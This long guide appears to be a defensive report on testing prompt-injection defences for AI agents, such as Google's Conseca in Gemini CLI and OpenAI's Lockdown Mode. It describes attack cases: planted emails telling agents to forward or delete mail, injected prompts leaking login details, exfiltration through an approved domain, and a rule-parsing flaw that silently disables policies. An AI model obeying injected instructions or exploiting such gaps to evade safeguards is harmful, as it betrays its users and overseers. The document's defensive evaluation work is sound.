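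Another option is to keep the test secret and let developers submit their systems to it. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST programme that does this with hidden datasets. The programme began with models that analyse images, so it does not yet help with prompt injection.

A team that withholds its attacks can still release a record of each case that gives an identifier, the defence's score and threshold, its decision, the agent's tool calls with sensitive details removed, and the outcome. The team can add a hash of each attack, so that anyone who later receives the text can confirm that it was the one tested. Outsiders could then tally the results themselves, though they would still have to trust the team that the attacks were fair.

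### If there are only a few days

A team with three or four days should keep the written claim, the record of what ran, the ordinary tasks, a small adaptive test done by hand, and a comparison with and without the defence on about 100 cases. It should also read every successful attack and a sample of the failed ones. It can drop the second model, the second framework and the full reproduction.

The adaptive test stays because it has changed results the most, as with Meta SecAlign's rise from 2% to 96%. It can also expose a weak defence quickly. If an attacker who has read the code can hijack half of all cases, the chance of failing on all ten of a random sample is about 0.1%. The ordinary tasks stay because they need few resources and a defence can score well by stopping the agent from working. Reading the records can reveal faults that more runs would only repeat.

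A short test is much better at exposing a bad defence than at confirming a good one. If attacks fail in all of 100 independent cases, the true success rate could still be 3%, three times the rate claimed in the example. If attacks succeed in only 5% of cases, ten tries would all fail about 60% of the time. A team that finds no weakness in a few days should report how many cases it tested and how many hours it spent, and treat the claim as unconfirmed.

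## Safety tools that ship switched off

Some defences against prompt injection come with a product but do nothing until a user or administrator switches them on. Two examples are Conseca, in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and Lockdown Mode, in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Conseca relies on a language model to write good rules, and there is little evidence of how well the model does so. Lockdown Mode instead removes functions that an attacker could use.

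### How Conseca handles a request

In January 2025, Google researchers Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed Conseca in *Contextual Agent Security*. They observe that the same action can be right for one request and wrong for another. Deleting emails is fine if the user asked for a clean-up, but not if she asked for a summary. A fixed rule must permit deletion in both cases or forbid it in both. Conseca instead has a language model write a new policy for each request, and ordinary program code checks every action against that policy.

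In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. Before the agent starts, the policy model receives her request, descriptions of the tools, some sample policies and whatever information the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype, this information was the date and time, usernames, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders. The policy model does not see the emails themselves, because a stranger could have written them. It returns a rule for each command, with a reason:

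| Command | Permitted? | Conditions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes | Sender is Alice, recipient has a work address, subject contains "urgent" | The task is to answer urgent work emails |
| Delete an email | No | None | The task does not involve deleting emails |

The agent then reads the inbox and proposes a reply to Bob, a colleague, with "urgent" in the subject line. The enforcement code checks the sender, recipient and subject against the patterns in the policy and lets the command run. If another email tells the agent to delete everything and the agent tries to, the code blocks the command and returns the reason. The agent adds that reason to its prompt and tries something else. After ten failed commands, the prototype stops working on the task.

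The malicious email can mislead the agent but can't change the policy, because the policy model wrote it without seeing any emails. Progent's policy is more exposed, since its policy model can revise the rules after seeing tool results. But Conseca's policy can't account for actions that depend on what the agent will find. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the policy model has to predict the request.

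Conseca's protection also depends on how well the model writes the rules, and even the paper's example has flaws. The subject pattern matches only lower-case letters, so the code would block a reply headed "URGENT". The model's stated reason for the recipient rule is to allow only the work addresses on Alice's list, but the rule accepts any address at the company. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to notice such mismatches. Developers can also ask users to approve each policy, but many users could not understand the patterns.

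### Evidence from the prototype

Tsai and Bagdasarian built a simple agent on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave it tools for handling files and email. They wrote 20 tasks and ran each one five times under four policies.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permits everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0 | Yes |
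| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Six of the tasks were too hard for the agent even without a policy, including one very similar to Alice's request. Conseca therefore stopped the agent from completing about two of the 14 tasks it could otherwise do. Both required the agent to write information from emails into a file. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that the policies blocked steps that a task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file first, and that their basic agent could not find another way.

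Even under the policy that forbade deletion, the agent usually completed a task that required it to remove duplicate files. It may have removed them with a command that the policy did not cover, or the researchers' test for completion may have been lenient. A second team would need to find out which before comparing its figures with these.

The security test used a single planted email, which asked the agent to forward certain messages to another employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her emails into categories. Conseca's code blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

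This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often. The paper gives no attack success rate and describes no adaptive attack. Trying one email on many tasks tells us little about other emails. The planted email also named a recipient at the company's own address, so the policy in Alice's example would have let the message through if its subject contained "urgent". The good result depended on the model writing stricter policies for the tasks in the test. Tsai and Bagdasarian call their results preliminary and want future tests to use data from real agents and ideas from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

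### Conseca in Gemini CLI

Google added Conseca to Gemini CLI in version 0.31.0. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* date that version to 27 February 2026 but do not list Conseca among its highlights. In August, Google's settings reference page, *Gemini CLI configuration*, listed Conseca as off by default. Google does not appear to have announced a change since then, but the latest version in early August was 0.54.0 and Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* now goes up to 0.62.0, so users should check the setting in their own installation.

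In the prototype, a language model wrote the policies but did not enforce them. Google says the shipped version uses one to "generate and enforce" policies, which may just be loose wording or may mean that a model now enforces them too. If so, the model may judge the same action differently on different occasions, and an attacker who controls part of a proposed command might be able to mislead it. Gemini CLI is open source, so anyone can settle the question by reading the code.

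Google's description also mentions only the user's prompt as the basis for a policy, while the prototype used addresses and file names too. With less information, the model might have to write broader rules, such as allowing mail to a whole company instead of one team. But leaving out file names could make a coding agent safer, because a project downloaded from a stranger contains file names the stranger chose.

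Nobody outside Google appears to have published a test of Conseca, as a prototype or a product, and Google does not appear to have published results for the shipped version. The prototype's result of 12 tasks out of 20 is a poor guide to the product because the product has newer models and different tools. Progent's effect on usefulness also differed greatly between its developers' tests and the outside re-run.

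In Gemini CLI's documented order of precedence, the settings file in a project folder overrides the user's own settings, so it could switch Conseca off even if the user had switched it on. An administrator can prevent this by enabling Conseca in the system settings file, which overrides both.

Gemini CLI also has a rule system, described in Google's *Policy engine*. Users and administrators write rules that allow a tool call, deny it or require confirmation. These rules do not depend on a model's judgment of each request, but someone has to write them in advance, work that Conseca is meant to avoid.

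### Other defaults in the same product

Gemini CLI has other protections besides Conseca that are off by default. The table shows several of the settings in the August reference.

| Setting | Default | Effect for a user who changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Off | No model writes a policy for the request |
| Tool-level sandboxing | Off | Individual tools run without their own isolation |
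| Redaction of environment variables | Off | Commands may be able to read secrets stored there |
| Confirmation before tool use | On | The user has to approve actions |
| Approval for all future sessions | Off | The user can't permanently waive a confirmation |
| Network access from the sandbox | Off | An agent inside the sandbox can't reach the internet |

The last two settings are safer when off, so counting the settings that are off would not show how cautious the product is.

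Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. Redaction removes variables that appear to hold secrets before the agent runs a command. According to Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an outside analysis of the code from February, the software looks for words such as "TOKEN" or "PASSWORD" in the names and for values in the format of common access keys.

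Agent Safehouse presents this redaction as always active, while Google lists it as off. Google may have changed the default between February and August. Both descriptions may also have been accurate in February, because the code that Agent Safehouse quotes passes the redaction function a configuration that could switch it off. Finding a safeguard in the code does not establish that it runs, so a tester needs to start the product with its default settings and check whether a command can read a dummy secret.

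### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare plans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began extending it to personal accounts and small-business plans on 4 June. The mode is meant to prevent one kind of harm, in which an injected instruction makes ChatGPT send private information to an attacker.

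Lockdown Mode removes ways for data to get out. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also disables file downloads, images in responses, and Agent Mode and Deep Research, which carry out longer tasks on the web. These restrictions are fixed, so they don't depend on a model to detect dangerous requests.

The mode is optional because of these losses. OpenAI intends it for people who face advanced threats, such as executives and security teams, and considers it "not necessary for most users". Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for web research would lose much of what they pay for. Some essential work depends on connected apps, so administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available.

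Fixed restrictions give incomplete protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes that an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still influence the model. For example, an injected instruction to end a summary with a remark about the weather could still succeed. OpenAI, as quoted by The Next Web, does not guarantee that data theft is impossible, because data might still leave through apps the user has kept on, an unforeseen combination of features or a new technique.

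The announcement gives no test results, but Lockdown Mode needs less evidence than Conseca. A tester can check whether ChatGPT makes live requests with the mode on, and the result should be the same however an attacker words the injection. It is harder to find every other way data could leave. Testers of Conseca would have to do that too, and also measure how often the model writes a policy that permits something harmful.

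### Why a tool may be off

The most obvious reason to leave a protection off is that it is still immature. In a May 2025 talk on Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian still listed as open questions whether people can trust model-written policies and what information should count as trusted. A vendor might sensibly make such a tool optional and learn from the people who try it.

Delay may also be a reason to leave such a tool off. Conseca needs an extra model call for each task, which can take several seconds, according to Tsai and Bagdasarian. That would be irritating in a ten-second task, though it would hardly matter in one that takes an hour. They suggest reusing policies for similar tasks, and in the talk they also suggested using a smaller model.

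A protection can also take away something users want, as Lockdown Mode does, or interfere with their existing set-up. For example, a script that downloads private software may need an access key from an environment variable, and would fail if redaction removed the key. Compatibility problems can be worse when software runs an agent unattended, because nobody can approve an action or correct a mistaken block. Yet these runs may need protection most. In *Gemini CLI*, a page about a security flaw in that product, the vendor PolicyLayer argues that unattended runs should have stricter rules because their input is untrusted.

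Conseca may be off because Google doubts its policies, because it slows the agent down, or because nobody has reviewed the default. The default alone does not show which reason applies. Google's entry for Conseca gives no reason, and the rest of the reference does not help much. It lists Conseca under security, not in its separate category for experimental features. Several features in that category are on by default, including one that lets the agent hand work to other agents, so a feature's default setting does not show whether it is experimental.

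Defaults also change at different speeds. In January 2026, Google made Gemini CLI treat folders as untrusted by default. On 17 February it introduced Plan Mode, in which the agent plans its work without changing anything, and it switched this on by default four weeks later. Conseca had been available for more than five months by August and was still off by default. The delay could be a sign of problems, but a tool that can block any action needs more testing than a planning mode.

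A tool that is on by default may also be unproven. Auto mode is the default on several Claude Code plans, but Anthropic does not consider it a security guarantee. A vendor may switch on a tool because it is better than what most users did before, even if it fails fairly often.

OpenAI gives users more information by putting an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features that connect its products to the network, and explaining what might go wrong and when the access is appropriate. It plans to remove the label from a feature once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. Although the label is only OpenAI's own judgment, it does show users which features the company considers riskier.

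### Who is responsible when the tool is off?

Some critics think optional protection mainly benefits the vendor. In an undated blog post, *Opt-In Safety Is Just Liability Transfer*, Torren writes that Microsoft fixed a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents, and added a setting that requires the user's confirmation before code runs, but left the setting off. If an attacker succeeds, Microsoft can point out that the customer could have turned the setting on. The post cites no law or contract, so it is better read as an argument about blame than about legal liability.

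Torren's best evidence comes from web browsers. A browser used to send a site's login cookie even when a different site had triggered the request, which allowed attackers to act in the user's name. Developers could restrict this with the SameSite setting, but most did not. According to Torren, the problem persisted until 2020, when Chrome applied a restriction by default. Developers are better placed than most users to understand a security setting, so if most of them didn't use SameSite, few users are likely to look for Conseca.

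The argument for letting users choose is that people face different risks and need different things from a product. OpenAI argues that some users may be comfortable with the risks of connected features and should be able to decide for themselves. If OpenAI forced Lockdown Mode on everyone, many people would lose useful features to prevent an attack they may never face. Some would probably move to a less restricted product.

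Teams may turn off a protection even if it is on by default. Matthew Hou, a reader who agrees with Torren, comments under the post that teams often disable safeguards soon after launch if the safeguards slow something down. He concludes that developers should build safety into the normal use of a product. But his experience also suggests that a tool with too many false alarms will not protect people for long, even if it ships switched on.

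The comparison with SameSite works better for some tools than for others. SameSite is a fixed rule, and browser makers could find out which sites it would break before changing the default. Redacting secrets is fairly similar, since a vendor can measure how many scripts fail and let users exempt the variables they need. For tools like this, Torren has a strong case that the vendor should do the work once instead of leaving it to every customer. The case is much weaker for Conseca, because making it the default now would impose a largely untested system on everyone and might lead them to trust their agents too much.

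A vendor can fairly expect users to take some responsibility for turning on a protection only if it tells them who needs it, what they will lose by using it and how well it works. OpenAI has explained who Lockdown Mode is for and what it removes, but not how it performed in tests. It would be unreasonable to blame an ordinary user for leaving it off, since OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most people. In its entry for Conseca, Google promises "an additional layer of protection" but doesn't say who should enable it or give any test results. Until Google publishes results, users have no more evidence for switching Conseca on than for leaving it off.

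## Testing a switched-off tool before enabling it

Suppose a company has 50 developers using a coding agent that comes with a safety tool switched off by default. The vendor has published little about how well the tool works, and no outside team has tested it. The company could wait for an outside test, switch the tool on for everyone today, or run its own trial. A trial can show whether the tool runs on the company's systems, what it blocks there and what it costs. It is much smaller than a replication and can't establish how well the defence works in general.

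### Adding a control or replacing one

How much evidence the company needs depends mainly on whether the tool adds to its existing safeguards or replaces any of them. A tool replaces a safeguard if the company removes or relaxes that safeguard because of it. Conseca is an addition as long as Gemini CLI still asks users to confirm risky actions, but it replaces human approval if the company enables it and then lets the agent run without confirmations.

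Let h be the share of harmful actions that the existing safeguard stops, and t the share that the tool stops. If the two miss harmful actions independently, together they stop a share of 1 − (1 − h)(1 − t). The table shows two invented tools at a company whose developers stop 30% of harmful actions, so h = 0.3.

| Share the tool stops | Developers alone | Developers and tool | Tool alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
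| 20% | 30% | 44% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 72% | 60% |

The weaker tool helps when added to the existing safeguard but does harm when it replaces it. To add a tool, the company mainly needs to know that it won't disrupt work or create a new weakness, but replacing a safeguard requires good evidence that t is higher than h for every kind of harm the safeguard stopped. For example, a tool that only detects injections can't fully replace approval prompts, because the prompts can also stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake.

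No tool is perfect, so a new one is best compared with the safeguard it replaces. On that basis, Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who run Claude Code without any checks, even though it misses 17% of overeager actions. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and those users have no safeguard to replace. Auto mode also blocked far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. But a company whose developers read commands carefully could still become less safe by switching, so it needs to measure how many dangerous commands its own developers catch.

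A weak safeguard can also make a mediocre replacement look good. If developers approve dangerous commands because they see too many prompts, the company could show them fewer prompts instead of replacing the safeguard. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the agent's access to files and the network, cut permission prompts by 84%.

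Some tools replace only part of an existing safeguard. Anthropic says that in auto mode, rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval still apply before the classifier decides. Anthropic's *permission modes* adds that rules forbidding an action apply even when the user has bypassed other checks. The company testing the tool should therefore list which of its current rules will still work with the tool on.

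### Does the tool run?

The trial can go through six stages, each with a condition for moving to the next.

| Stage | What the company does | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function check | Provokes blocks and errors on purpose | The tool blocks what it should, and its errors are visible |
| 2. Baseline | Records ordinary work with the tool off | Figures exist for completed tasks, delays and refused actions |
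| 3. Shadow mode | Lets the tool record decisions without enforcing them | False alarms stay below a limit set in advance |
| 4. Paired runs | Runs the same tasks with the tool on and off, some with planted injections | Fewer injections succeed, and ordinary work suffers little |
| 5. Small group | Enables the tool for a few developers | No condition for withdrawal applies |
| 6. Repeats | Reruns a short test after each change of model or version | The results are no worse than before |

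A documented fault in Gemini CLI's rule system shows why the function check comes first. Gemini CLI can get extra tools from MCP servers, and it forms each tool's full name by joining "mcp", the server's name and the tool's own name with underscores. To identify a tool's server, the rule system reads from the end of "mcp_" to the next underscore.

Suppose the company has a server called payroll_archive with a tool called delete_record. The tool's full name is mcp_payroll_archive_delete_record, which the rule system parses as a server called "payroll" and a tool called "archive_delete_record". A rule that forbids every tool on payroll_archive might then match nothing, so a lower-priority rule would apply and could allow the call. Google warns that an underscore in a server's name can cause security policies to "fail silently" and advises using hyphens.

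An administrator could easily miss this. Google Cloud's *known issues* describes an error that appears when a server's name contains unusual characters, but underscores don't trigger it. Someone who uses an underscore may therefore never find out, though someone who uses a space probably will quickly.

The company should therefore test its rules on the real servers. A trial server called "test" has no underscore in its name, so a rule could work there but fail on payroll_archive. For each important rule, a tester can have the agent attempt one harmless call that the rule forbids and one that it permits. The permitted call is necessary because a tool that blocks everything would pass a test of forbidden calls alone.

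Rules can also fail for other reasons. Google says that rule files in a project folder currently have no effect, and that Gemini CLI ignores an administrator's rules in the standard system folder if that folder fails a check on who owns it and who can change it. Docker's *MCP access policies*, which covers a different product, explains that policy applies at two points in a server's life and a rule for one doesn't automatically cover the other. Google doesn't report the underscore fault for Conseca itself, but Conseca can still be inactive after someone enables it, because its setting takes effect only after a restart.

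The company also needs to know whether the tool lets actions through when it hits an error (fails open) or blocks them (fails closed). A tester can find out by cutting the tool's connection to the model it relies on, or by giving the tool an invalid access key. Google's entry for Conseca doesn't cover this case.

Failing open is more acceptable when the tool adds to existing defences, because the company returns to its earlier level of protection. If the tool has replaced human approval, failing open leaves neither in place. But if the tool fails closed, a fault at the vendor could stop all 50 developers from working with the agent.

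Unattended runs need a separate check because nobody is there to answer questions. In an unattended Gemini CLI run, rules that normally require the user's approval block the action instead. Claude Code normally hands control to the user after repeated blocks in auto mode, but Anthropic says an unattended run ends. Both behaviours are safe, but staff could find on Monday that none of the weekend jobs had finished.

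### A baseline and shadow mode

Before enabling the tool, the company should spend a week or two recording how many tasks the agent completes, how long those tasks take, how many prompts developers see and how many actions developers refuse. Without these figures, people may blame the new tool for delays and failures that were already common.

If the tool will replace human approval, the baseline has to include how well developers review commands. Real dangerous commands are probably too rare to measure this, so the company can use the method from Anthropic's study of paid testers and occasionally change the text of an approval prompt to show a dangerous command that will not run. It should tell developers that tests will happen, but not when.

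In shadow mode, the tool records what it would have blocked but lets every action through. DefenseClaw, a guard for coding agents, works this way by default. Cisco's guide to using it with Gemini CLI lists this mode as "observe", alongside a mode that blocks actions. Another setting determines whether DefenseClaw allows or blocks actions when the guard itself fails. Google lists only an on/off switch for Conseca, so a company would have to approximate shadow mode by repeating real requests in an isolated copy of its systems, where a mistaken block does no harm.

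Shadow mode measures false alarms well, because the tool sees the company's real work. It is much worse at measuring missed attacks, which leave no alarm. Anthropic points out that after an injection has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Shadow mode also can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked, because the tool doesn't block anything. In real use, a blocked agent might find another way to finish the task or give up.

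### Why most alarms will be false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary tool calls, so even an accurate detection tool produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a developer's agent makes 400 tool calls a day, and one call in 10,000 carries an injection. The detection tool catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless calls.

- The agent meets 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04 injections a day, or one every 25 days.
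- The tool raises 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 true alarms a day, or one every 28 days.
- It raises 399.96 × 0.015, or about six, false alarms a day.
- Dividing the last figure by the one before gives about 167 false alarms for each true one.

In general, if π is the share of calls that carry an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the number of false alarms per true alarm is (1 − π)f / (πd). Raising d from 90% to 100% reduces this ratio only from 167 to 150, while halving f cuts it in half. The next table changes only the false-positive rate.

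| False-positive rate | False alarms per developer per day | False alarms per true alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.5% | 34 | 944 |
| 1.5% | 6 | 167 |
| 0.4% | 1.6 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 11 |

According to Anthropic, the first stage of auto mode's classifier would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions on its own, and the second stage reduces this to 0.4%. The second stage also raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer false alarms.

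At the same rates, 50 developers would make 200,000 calls during ten working days of shadow mode, and 20 of those calls would carry an injection. The tool would raise about 3,018 alarms, 18 of them true. The share of calls flagged, 1.51%, is almost exactly the false-positive rate, so the company can estimate that rate without reading every alarm. Estimating the detection rate from the same records would be nearly impossible, because nobody would know about the two missed injections.

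A ratio of 167 false alarms to one true alarm may still be acceptable. If a developer needs two minutes to deal with each false alarm, the company spends about five and a half hours for every injection the tool catches. That is worth the time if the injection would have published customer records, but not if it would have added a remark about the weather to a summary. The ratio also depends on how common attacks are, which the company has to guess. If one call in a million contained an injection, there would be nearly 17,000 false alarms for each true one.

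### What repeated alarms do to users

The estimate of five and a half hours holds only if developers examine every alarm properly. Someone who has dismissed 167 false alarms is unlikely to look closely at the next one, and may switch the tool off.

The best evidence for this comes from approval prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of them, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic says that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each. Most of the approved actions were probably harmless, but many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reported that in June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. It also reported that 62% had either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

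Some of this may reflect a different style of supervision. Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs that it has gone wrong instead of judging each step. Anthropic doubts that this approach will work as well when agents write more complicated commands or several agents run at once.

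Because of alarm fatigue, a tool can detect most attacks but stop few of them. If the invented tool asks the user what to do about each alarm, and users refuse only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the paid testers did, 90% detection stops only about 12% of attacks. A clear warning from a security tool might get more attention than a routine prompt. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

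A tool can avoid much of this fatigue by blocking the action and letting the agent try another approach, as auto mode does. A false alarm then usually requires one extra attempt by the agent and no human attention. The company still needs to read a sample of the blocks, because otherwise nobody will notice if the tool keeps preventing legitimate work. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, found at least one block in about 10% of its auto mode sessions, which is few enough for a person to sample.

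### Paired runs with planted injections

Shadow mode provides little evidence about detection, so the company has to plant its own injections. It can take about 40 typical tasks, prepare two identical copies of the files and accounts involved, and run each task once with the tool on and once with it off. Everything else should stay the same, including the model version.

The planted instructions need a harmless, easily checked goal, such as creating an empty file with a particular name. The copies should contain only invented data and dummy passwords. Before the comparison, the company should confirm that each injection works with the tool off.

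Test injections can reach agents outside the test. After an internal exercise at Anthropic, employees shared a working malicious prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added distinctive text to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A company running its own trial should mark its test material the same way, keep it out of shared channels and delete it afterwards.

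Suppose the agent completes 35 of 40 ordinary tasks with the tool off and 31 with it on. If five tasks failed only with the tool on and one failed only with it off, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.22, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The company can add more tasks, but reading the records of those five failures is quicker and may show whether the tool caused them.

Suppose also that 30 injections work with the tool off and none works with it on. If the 30 cases are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate with the tool on is 9.5%, which is far too high to confirm a vendor's claim of 1%. But a company whose developers stop only 30% of harmful actions doesn't need to confirm that claim. A tool that stops at least 90% of these attacks is clearly better than the developers, provided they would stop no more than 30% of them.

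The result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and people inside the company wrote those without much practice. After reading the tool's documentation, one person should spend at least a day trying to get past it. If that person succeeds easily, the company shouldn't use the tool as a replacement, whatever the other 30 cases showed.

The test should also include harms that the tool may not be able to stop. In the exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send login details to an outside address, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a defence that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch. Conseca bases its policies on the user's prompt, so it would probably miss the attack too. Anthropic concludes that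 only restrictions on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the attack.

### Risks that the tool brings

A safety tool has access to the company's systems and may have flaws of its own. Symbiotic Security's *Who Scans the Scanners?* describes a vulnerability the firm found in Google's Gemini CLI security extension, which checks code for weaknesses. Google has since fixed the vulnerability. Before a trial, the company should find out what the tool can read and change, and give it no more access than it needs.

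Restrictions on network access can fail too. Anthropic built a filter for its product Claude Cowork that let the agent contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents through that service to an attacker's account. The filter worked as designed, but its designers had not considered everything someone could do at an approved address. Anthropic observes that the standard isolation software in its products held up, while its own custom component failed.

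Some tools send data to another model. DefenseClaw can have a language model review the events its simpler checks have flagged, and the example in Cisco's guide uses a model from Anthropic. A company that has approved sending its source code to Google may not have approved sending it to a second AI company. Shadow mode doesn't avoid this problem, because the tool has to read the data even if it blocks nothing.

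Delay is easier to measure. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists added delay and excessive blocking as drawbacks of one of its filters, while Anthropic expected auto mode to have a small effect on speed and cost. Over a day with 400 tool calls, a half-second check on each call would add a little over three minutes, and a 2.5-second check, like CASCADE's reviews by Llama 3, would add about 17.

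Adding a protective tool can also unintentionally weaken an existing safeguard. Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the rest of the user's files. This isolation prevented companies' security software from seeing what the agent was doing. Administrators can retrieve the logs later, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

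The hardest risk to measure is that people give an agent more access because they feel protected. If a tool halves the chance of a successful attack but developers let the agent reach three times as much valuable data, the expected loss rises by half. No study of prompt injection defences appears to have measured how often this happens, but it is plausible because companies do expand access as safeguards improve. Anthropic, for example, writes that it now routinely gives Claude access it would have rejected a year earlier. Anthropic presents this as a deliberate trade-off, but a developer in a hurry may do the same without thinking about it. The company should therefore leave the agent's access unchanged during the trial.

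### A small group, then everyone

Once the paired runs have gone well, the company can enable the tool for perhaps five of its 50 developers. The group should include developers who do different kinds of work, and not all of them should be volunteers, who may tolerate more interruptions than their colleagues. If the tool will eventually replace human approval, these developers should keep approving or rejecting actions during this stage. The company can then compare each developer's decisions with the tool's and examine the actions that only one of them would have stopped.

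Before the group starts, the company should write down what would make it withdraw the tool. Reasonable conditions for the invented company might be:

- The tool wrongly blocks more than two actions per developer per day for a week.
- More than one developer in the group switches it off.
- It lets through a planted injection that it stopped during the paired runs.
- It stops working for an hour without anyone receiving a warning.
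- Someone reports a serious flaw in the tool and the vendor has no fix.

Developers may be able to switch the tool off without telling anyone. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* notes that users with sufficient privileges can change Gemini CLI's system-wide settings but can't override controls set through the company's management console. Many developers have those privileges on their own computers, so the company should check the setting on each machine.

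The company also has to be able to withdraw the tool after enabling it. Anthropic says that auto mode leaves a user's permission rules unchanged in the settings file, and that any rules it sets aside apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone. Switching off Conseca requires a restart, which could interrupt a long task. The company should practise withdrawing the tool once while only five people depend on it.

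A smaller version of the trial has to continue after everyone has the tool, because the results apply only to the versions tested. Gemini CLI updates itself by default. Switching off updates would keep the tested version but delay security fixes, so it is usually better to update the small group first and rerun the function check, 10 or 20 ordinary tasks and the planted injections. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that a trusted MCP server can also add new tools without notice, and the company's rules may not cover them.

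Sometimes a vendor changes the default before a company has finished its trial. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. In Claude Code, an administrator who needs more time can set a different default for everyone.

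### Enabling a tool before anyone has replicated the results

An outside team could take years to replicate the vendor's results, and for many tools no one ever will. Meanwhile, users go without whatever protection the tool provides. At the invented company, 50 developers' agents meet two injections a day between them. If one in ten of these would hijack an agent without the tool, the company will have about 25 hijacks in six months. Even if the tool stops only 45% of them, half the claimed rate, switching it on now would prevent about 11. If the tool proves useless, the company can switch it off again.

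In the same example, the tool would raise 300 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, they would take up ten hours of developers' time a day, or about 110 hours for each hijack prevented. If the agent can deal with most false alarms by trying another approach, developers would lose almost no time, and the case for enabling the tool early would be much stronger.

The case for waiting is that switching off the tool may not undo its effects. Leaked data cannot be made secret again, and developers who have stopped reading commands may not start again. Those who have learned to dismiss one tool's warnings may dismiss a better tool's warnings too. Managers may have used the tool to justify giving the agent access to production systems, and people will have built work processes around that access. An in-house trial can miss weaknesses that a skilled attacker would find, so good early results could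 encourage these habits and decisions.

The case for enabling a tool early is usually stronger when it adds to existing safeguards. A company can reasonably enable a tool whose results haven't been replicated if the existing safeguards stay in place, the function check shows that errors are visible, false alarms are easy to handle, and the company accepts where the data goes. If the tool then proves weak, the company has lost some time and money but is about as safe as before.

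The company should wait for outside evidence, ideally including an adaptive test, before using the tool to replace careful human review of irreversible actions, such as payments or changes to production systems. It should also wait if the tool fails open without warning or would be the only safeguard on unattended runs that handle sensitive data.

Replacing the old safeguard without a replication can still make sense when it gives little protection in practice. If the baseline shows that developers approve nearly every planted dangerous command, or that they already run the agent with all checks off, even a mediocre tool will probably do better. The company should then also limit the agent's access to files and the network, since those limits don't depend on the tool's detection rate.

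By these conditions, a company that uses Gemini CLI could reasonably try Conseca now, as long as it keeps the confirmations on. Administrators can enforce this with a separate setting that disables the mode in which Gemini CLI approves every action automatically.
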